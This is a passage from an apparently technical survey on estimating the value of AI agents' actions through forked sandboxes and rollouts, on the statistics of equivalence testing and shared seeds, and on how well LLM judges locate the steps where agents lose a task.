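Both paths use the same drawn numbers, so the comparison holds the simulated world fixed. But the numbers have little to do with whether a call works. The distribution for p centres on roughly the success rate of all logged runs together, regardless of how runs with that tool turned out. The distribution for r centres on roughly how often the second tool follows the first, so the simulator treats common sequences as reliable. For example, if a booking call follows a flight search 90 times in the logs and a baggage policy check follows it 10 times, the average reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.17 when the smoothing constant λ (unrelated to the cost weight above) is 1.

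It also penalizes length, because every factor is below 1. A path of two tools with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, joined by an arrow with a reliability of 0.7, scores 0.21. Adding a third tool with a probability of 0.6 and another arrow of 0.7 cuts the score to 0.09, even if the third call is an essential check. A judge trained mainly on such pairs could learn to favor familiar, short continuations, and perturbation tests are meant to detect biases of this kind.

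The third source is simulation by a language model. The researchers show the model the history, the tool the agent used and a plausible alternative, and ask it five times to simulate how the task would continue after each tool. A tool's value is the share of valid answers in which the task succeeds after its use. They discard pairs with fewer than three valid answers or with inconsistent ones. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model that overrates confident calls may do so all five times. If a tester used these values to check a judge with the same bias, the judge would agree with them and pass.

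All three sources seem to help training. The complete method succeeded on 49.7% of tasks, averaged over three benchmarks and two agents. The success rate fell to 38.6% without the simulator pairs, 39.6% without the logged pairs, and 43.9% without the imagined pairs. GPT-4o judged success from the trajectories, and partial completion counted as success, so these rates are weak evidence that the values are accurate.

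Li and colleagues also compared the model's predicted differences in value with those in held-out logs. The correlation was 0.90 on TOUCAN, where tasks take about three calls, but only 0.31 on Toolathlon, where they take about 13.

### What a fork has to copy

A real fork needs a copy of everything that could affect the rest of the task. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the right amount to copy as everything that a live session depends on, directly or indirectly. In its example, an agent has loaded data into a Python program with an open database connection. If the fork copies only the database, the program may keep using outdated information about the database's tables. If it copies only the program, both branches write to the same database, and changes made in one appear in the other.

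| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the fork leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Files | One branch overwrites a file that the other needs |
| Running programs and their memory | The agent loses open applications, variables and unsaved work |
| Databases and open connections | Changes from one branch appear in the other |
| Remote services | Both branches act on the same account |
| Simulated user | The user forgets a promise or knows something from the other branch |
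| The agent's history | The agent in the second branch remembers the first |

The simulated user is easy to overlook when copying a sandbox because it is not part of the computer. It is usually another language model with its own instructions, private facts and record of the conversation. In the scenarios where Liu and colleagues moved the missing fact, which action was better depended on the user's private knowledge. Even with a perfect copy, a user model that samples its replies may answer the same question differently in two branches. This adds noise, which more rollouts can average out.

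Copying a sandbox's files is fast, but copying its memory takes longer. Ang and colleagues built Checkpoint-lite, a tool that saves a file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, because unchanged files stay shared between copies. Saving 2 GB with ordinary containers took 11.2 seconds. For 1 GB of files and memory together, Checkpoint-lite took 1.46 seconds, against 8.84 seconds for a standard combination of Podman, which runs containers, and CRIU, which saves running processes. At those speeds, saving the files and memory at 1,036 decision points would take about 25 minutes with Checkpoint-lite, or two and a half hours with Podman and CRIU. Either is acceptable for a test set that is built once, since running the branches to the end is likely to take far longer.

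Databases are harder to branch. Some products have built-in branching, but it was designed for a few long-lived branches made by people. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on the patterns agents produce, which involve many short-lived branches, and none completed the benchmark. In a 1,000-step search, Neon stopped after 3% because it limits the number of simultaneous branches, and DoltgreSQL had finished 17% when it reached the two-hour limit.

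Memory limits how many branches can run at once. If a sandbox with a browser and desktop applications needs 4 GB, 256 of them need about a terabyte. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) forks the whole workspace while it is running, including its programs, memory, files and graphical interface. Branches share each page of memory until one of them changes it. At 256 simultaneous rollouts, CRIU's peak memory use was about 1.8 times that of BunshinRL. The complete training system, which also reuses the results of earlier tool calls and runs likely calls in advance, cut rollout time by 23%.

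A tester without such a system could start each branch from the beginning and repeat the recorded calls up to the decision. Huang and colleagues warn that timing, background activity or new responses from remote services can lead to a different state. The two actions would then start from different states, and the tester could mistake a difference between the states for a difference between the actions.

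### What a fork cannot copy

A local copy doesn't include the state of external servers. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for some services by recording how to undo each change. The working version supports databases. Before the agent's request alters a table, a proxy saves the old rows, and afterwards it records which rows the request affected. To return to an earlier point, the system undoes the recorded changes in reverse order and restores the local files and programs. Saving and restoring state this way added 1% to 3% to the completion time of administration tasks.

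Undoing is weaker than copying, because two branches can't use the service at once. If a service can undo changes but has no branches of its own, Planarian cuts the forked copy off from it. A tester can still build a pair by running the first action to the end, rolling everything back and then running the second. This works only if nobody else has changed the relevant data in the meantime. Guo and colleagues design the rollback to keep the agent's memory of the failed attempt, so that the agent can learn from it. A tester building a counterfactual pair would have to erase that memory, or the second action would start with a different history.

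Some effects, such as sent emails, can't be copied or undone. Planarian refuses requests that it can't reverse, which is sensible for safety but means that it can't measure the value of sending an email. Live websites are a milder case because the agent can often revisit the page, but the price or the number of seats may have changed between the first branch and the second.

For outside services that offer no saved versions, Ang and colleagues suggest replaying recorded responses or using a model to predict them. A recording only covers requests already made. If the agent originally searched for Monday flights and the alternative action searches for Tuesday flights, the second search has no recorded response. A predictive model can always produce a response, but the measured value then depends on how well the model imitates the service.

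Irreversible actions matter most and are the hardest to measure outside a simulation. Liu and colleagues could run them because nothing in ToolSandbox reaches a real person, but they still make up only 7% of the outcomes. How well the measured values apply to a real mail server or bank depends on details the simulation may lack, such as delayed requests and customers who react badly to a second message.

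### Turning training pairs into a test of a judge

Researchers built most of these pairs to train or guide agents. That purpose requires one action to be better, but the reason hardly matters. A test for bias needs pairs in which the tester knows what differs, and some in which the two actions have equal value.

Training methods tend to discard pairs of equally good actions. Yuan and colleagues keep only pairs of a success and a failure, and Liu and colleagues exclude ties from the ranking part of training. Yet equal pairs are the ones that can expose a bias. In the ToolSandbox data, the choice of category made no difference to utility at 12.6% of decision points, so those points would be a natural place to look for equal pairs. A tie between two single runs is only weak evidence that the actions are equally good, because two actions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 will both succeed 45%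 of the time.

The judge must also score the same quantity that the values measure. Suppose two actions both succeed, one at a cost of 0.1 and the other at 0.4. Their utilities are 0.9 and 0.6, but a judge asked for the chance of success should score them equally. A tester who compared those scores with the utilities would wrongly report an error.

To isolate a feature, the tester can add an edited version of each action to the pair. If an edit changes the tool call, the edited version gets its own branch from the saved state.

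In an invented pair, action A is worth 0.80 and action B is worth 0.30. The tester adds a confident sentence to the judge's copy of each action.

| Action | Value | Score without the sentence | Score with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The sentence adds 0.08 to both scores, so b = 0.08. Without the sentence, A and B differ by 0.50 in value and 0.20 in score, which suggests that k = 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. The estimate of k is less reliable than that of b, because A and B differ in other ways that may affect the judge's scores. The tester would have to average over many pairs in which the better action is no more likely than the worse one to be longer, more familiar or more detailed.

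The bias changes the judge's decision when k × ΔQ is less than b, which here means a true difference in value below 0.08/0.4 = 0.20. The judge then prefers a worse action with the confident sentence to a better one without it. The difference between A and B is well above 0.20, but an action worth 0.65 is close enough to A that the judge would choose it if it came with the sentence.

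## How precisely can an action's value be measured, and do judges agree with it?

The values in a counterfactual action pair are estimated from rollouts. Twenty rollouts of each action are usually enough to show that one worth 0.80 is better than one worth 0.30. Showing that two actions are equally good, as a test for bias requires, takes far more rollouts.

### Showing that two values are nearly equal

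Suppose a tester edits a tool call, runs each version 20 times, and counts 12 successes for the original and 10 for the edited version. A significance test finds no reliable difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the drop in success rate runs from −0.16 to 0.36, so the edit may have lowered the call's value by as much as 0.36. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often report a result like this as "no effect" when the study may have been too small to detect one.

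An equivalence test takes a meaningful difference between two values, rather than no difference, as its null hypothesis. The tester first chooses a margin m, below which a difference is too small to matter, and concludes that the values are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −m and +m. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of +m or more and one against a difference of −m or less.

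If the true difference is zero, the number of independent rollouts needed for each action is approximately

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.5 for an action that succeeds half the time. The 1.645 sets the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the values are equal. A margin of 0.05 requires 1,713 rollouts of each action, and a margin of 0.10 requires 429. Lakens's table gives the same figures for these margins, which equal 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Results vary less when success is almost certain, so at success rates near 0.95 a margin of 0.05 requires only about 326 rollouts of each action.

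The usual figure for 80% power is 0.842, but an equivalence test uses 1.282 because it can fail at either end of the margin, so each end can have only half of the permitted 20% failure rate. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, uses 1.282 when the true difference is zero. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.842 to plan comparisons between language models and their compressed versions, and the resulting sample sizes give about 60% power.

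The margin has to be well below the bias the tester hopes to find. Suppose an edit raises a judge's score by 0.08, and the tester has shown only that the value changed by less than 0.05. If the judge's score moves one for one with value, its bias could be between 0.03 and 0.13.

A tester who needs only the average bias can spread the rollouts over many items. Nine rollouts of each version on each of 200 items would be enough to show that the edits changed the average value by less than 0.05. They would not show that any single edit was harmless, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of them the two models answered different questions correctly.

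### Sharing the random seed

Pairing the rollouts can reduce these numbers. A language model picks each word partly at random, using a random number generator that starts from a seed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran different models on the same question with the same seed. At each position, their program adds a random number to the log probability of every possible next word and picks the word with the highest total. Two models that assign the same probabilities therefore pick the same word. Sharing the seed changes which runs resemble each other but does not change any model's success rate.

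The saving comes from the covariance term in

Var(Y_A − Y_B) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B)

where Y_A and Y_B are the results of two paired runs. The covariance is zero for independent runs and positive if the paired runs tend to succeed or fail together. When every run simply succeeds or fails and the success rates are equal, the variance of the difference is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. Call that share d. The number of pairs needed is then about 8.56 × d / m².

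| Pairs that end differently | Pairs needed for a margin of 0.05 | Pairs needed for a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent runs, success rates of 0.5) | 1,713 | 429 |
| 30% | 1,028 | 257 |
| 12.5% | 429 | 108 |
| 10% | 343 | 86 |

The 30% row represents a saving of 40%, which Corvelo Benz and colleagues found for two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The 12.5% row represents a saving of 75%, the largest they found for very similar models. Sharing the seed saved nothing for models that differed a lot, because their results were essentially uncorrelated.

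The 40% figure comes from comparing models, rather than actions, on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. An agent's run can contain thousands of words, and one different word early on can change everything after it. Shared seeds should therefore help most with small edits, such as reordered arguments, that barely change the probabilities of the agent's next words. These are also the edits for which a tester most needs to show equivalence.

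The saving is very large when every pair ends alike. Two success rates can't differ by more than the share of pairs that end differently. If 59 independently seeded pairs all end alike, we can be 95% confident that this share is below 5%, and therefore that the success rates differ by less than 0.05.

The tester also has to share the seeds of the simulated user and of any tool that behaves randomly. Some noise may remain even then, because a model server can give varying results at temperature zero, as Liu and colleagues note.

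### When most single comparisons favour the worse action

Liu and colleagues labelled their ToolSandbox actions with one rollout each. They prove that a ranking model trained on such labels can learn the wrong order even from unlimited data. This happens when one action usually beats another by a little but occasionally loses by a lot.

Suppose an agent has to change a live settings file. Action B makes a backup first, which costs 0.1, and every run then succeeds with a score of 0.9. Action A changes the file at once. In 80% of runs this works and scores 1.0. In the other 20%, the agent later damages the file, fails the task and spends 0.1 asking for help, for a score of −0.1. So A beats B by 0.1 in 80% of runs and loses by 1.0 in 20%, and the average difference is

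0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.12

A is the worse action, yet it wins four out of five single comparisons.

The ranking part of Liu and colleagues' training uses the penalty

max(0, |D| − sign(D) × d)

where D is the observed difference between two actions and d is the difference the model predicts. Start from a prediction of zero and raise it slightly in favour of A. The penalty falls on every pair that A won and rises by the same amount on every pair that B won, however large the wins were. The more frequent winner therefore determines the direction. In the backup example, the average penalty is lowest at d = 0.1, so a model trained on this penalty alone would learn that A is better by 0.1. More pairs of the same kind would only make that result firmer.

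Their full training method also fits predictions to the outcomes themselves using squared error, which pulls the predictions towards the average outcome. Another remedy is to average several rollouts of each action before comparing them. With ten rollouts of A, the averages are in the right order 89% of the time. They are in the wrong order the other 11% because a single failed rollout is enough to bring A's average below B's.

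Testing a judge against single-rollout labels can mislead in the same way. A judge that prefers A would agree with 80% of the labels, while one that correctly prefers B would agree with 20%.

This reversal can't happen if every run scores either 0 or 1, because all wins are then the same size and the action that wins more often has the higher average. But single comparisons are still noisy. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time, the worse one wins 40% of the comparisons that don't tie.

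### Rebuilding a failed run step by step

Measuring value along real runs takes a lot of work, as the bug-fixing study by Shen and colleagues shows. To recreate the environment at each of about 24 points in a failed run, a program started a fresh container and repeated the agent's recorded commands in order. After every command, it compared the new output, return code and list of changed files with the originals. It used 26 rules, fixed in advance, to ignore values that naturally vary, such as times and memory addresses. If anything else differed, the researchers dropped the run. Otherwise, they saved the container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that.

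They then gave the agent its own recorded history, with nothing added, and let it continue from the saved state with a new seed and whatever remained of its 100 steps. The benchmark's own tests graded the result. The researchers began with eight restarts at each saved point. Where the success rate fell by 0.25 or more between neighbouring points, they tested the steps in between to locate the drop more precisely. They then increased the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop. To certify a point of no return, they used 24 restarts. If none succeeded, the upper confidence limit on the chance of success was 0.10, below their threshold of 0.15.

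Even with this much computation, the estimates are coarse. Each run uses roughly 330 restarts, fewer than half of the 858 needed to show that the values at two points agree within 0.10. When the researchers repeated eight restarts at each of 30 points, the success rates matched exactly at 21, but 15 of those were points where no restart succeeded either time. Among the 15 points where at least one restart succeeded, the two rates matched at only six.

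Finding the worst step is even harder. Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, and it found the exact step with the largest drop in 28% of trials and came within three steps of it in 47%. In 30 of the 47 runs, the value fell gradually over many steps, so the largest drop was only a modest part of the loss. The point of no return is easier to locate reliably, since it requires only that the chance of success be low from there on.

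### Do judges mark the steps where value falls?

The four OpenAI models that marked the first mistake in these runs also read ten successful ones. Three of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and the older o3, all agreed with one another on only 3 of the 57 runs. When asked three times about each of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer every time on 6 runs, o3 on 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 15. But GPT-6.1 Sol also marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

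Claude Opus 5.5 and the human annotator marked 30 of the failed runs from plain pages, without knowing how the runs had ended. They agreed on 15.

The table compares all these marks with the measured values. The third column covers only marked steps that the researchers tested with at least 16 restarts on each side. The last column is the average share of a run's lost value that fell within one step of the mark, counting a "no mistake" answer as zero.

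| Who marked the step | Marks at the largest drop | Marked steps with no measured drop | Share of the loss near the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 9% |
| o3 | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 19 | 9 of 12 | 8% |
| Human annotator | 2 of 23 | 5 of 10 | 14% |
| A random step | – | – | 4% |

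The better judges beat a random guess, but most of the loss in success rate occurs at steps they don't mark. In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided the bug was in a different part and searched for files there. None of the 32 restarts after that step succeeded. Three of the OpenAI models marked step 17, where the agent first spelled out its wrong diagnosis, and o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed.

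The agent now had a wrong idea in its history, which probably ruined the run. The file search itself did no damage, and a judge that looks only at tool calls would have little reason to object to it.

A step with no measured drop may still have lowered the chance of success, because sixteen restarts on each side are far too few for an equivalence test. If a step lowered the chance from 0.5 to 0.4, this measurement would show no drop about a third of the time. The count also includes marks after the point of no return, when success was already very unlikely. Excluding those leaves 119 marks, at least 64 of which showed no drop. There is firmer evidence that the marks rarely coincided with a large drop. Of the 95 distinct steps that the four models marked and the researchers tested, only four had a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

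Shen and colleagues conclude that judges miss the steps where the agent loses the task. Another explanation is that their measure gives too little weight to mistakes the agent makes habitually. Suppose the right action leads to success 90% of the time, the wrong one never does, and the agent takes the wrong one nine times out of ten. Its chance of success before the choice is 0.09, so the wrong action lowers it by only 0.09, although the two actions differ in value by 0.90. A judge that marks this step has found a serious mistake, but the measured chance of success hardly changes there. To measure the full difference, a tester would have to fork the state and run the right action as well.

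The judges' error marks were a poor guide to when an agent should start over, which depends on the agent's own chances of success. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the first point where a fresh start was worth at least 0.10 more than continuing would raise the success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting wherever a judge marked an error would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. The marks often came too late in failed runs, and restarting at them also interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

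### How selection affects the results

Of the 94 runs the researchers tried to rebuild, 70 (74%) replayed exactly. In nearly all of the other 24, the files matched but a command had printed something different, such as a random token or a list in another order. The first mismatch occurred at a test run in seven of the 24 and at a Python script in another seven.

The runs that remain may therefore be unusually deterministic. Exact replay tends to exclude runs in which a test passes on one attempt and fails on the next. Such a test can easily mislead an agent, and a judge would need to recognize it as unreliable. The researchers replaced dropped runs with others of similar length and ending, which keeps those features balanced but can't restore the runs with unreliable tests. The replay rate among the selected failures varied from 60% for longer runs that ended with a submission to 90% for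 runs that used up all their steps. These agents worked in sealed containers without network access, and runs on live websites would probably replay less often.

Using only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts also narrows the sample. Of the 150 tasks, 21 qualified, while the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none. The rule makes sense because a single step can't lower the chance of success much if that chance is already near zero. But the results then apply only to tasks on which the agent's success was uncertain.

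Choosing cases by noisy estimates exaggerates the differences between them. Shen and colleagues tested their restart rule with 240 new runs, and 39% succeeded. The original estimates had predicted 45% for restarting and 26% for continuing, so restarting still helped, but by 13 percentage points instead of 19. The shortfall was clearest in 13 cases where the rule restarted from the beginning. New runs did worse than predicted in nine and better in none. Restarting from step 0 looks good only if the original eight attempts happened to go well, and new attempts tend to be closer to average. A tester who picks action pairs because their measured values differ a lot, or hardly at all, should also measure those values again with new rollouts before comparing them with a judge's scores.

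An agent that repairs mistakes, as models also do in mathematics, hides part of their cost. If an unrepaired mistake lowers the chance of success by L, and the agent repairs it with probability r, the measured drop is

L × (1 − r)

With L = 0.80, the drop is 0.64 for an agent that repairs the mistake 20% of the time and 0.04 for one that repairs it 95% of the time. The smaller drop is within a margin of 0.05, so with enough rollouts an equivalence test could classify a real mistake as harmless.

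Measured drops are also harder to interpret when the agent is weak. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 34% of attempts, compared with 68% for the main agent. The judges' marks looked much the same, with no measured drop at 63% of the tested steps. But 58% of this agent's restarts ran out of steps. When the researchers gave it the full 100 steps after every restart in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved later in all ten. For an agent this slow, much of the drop that seems to come from an action actually comes from having fewer steps left.
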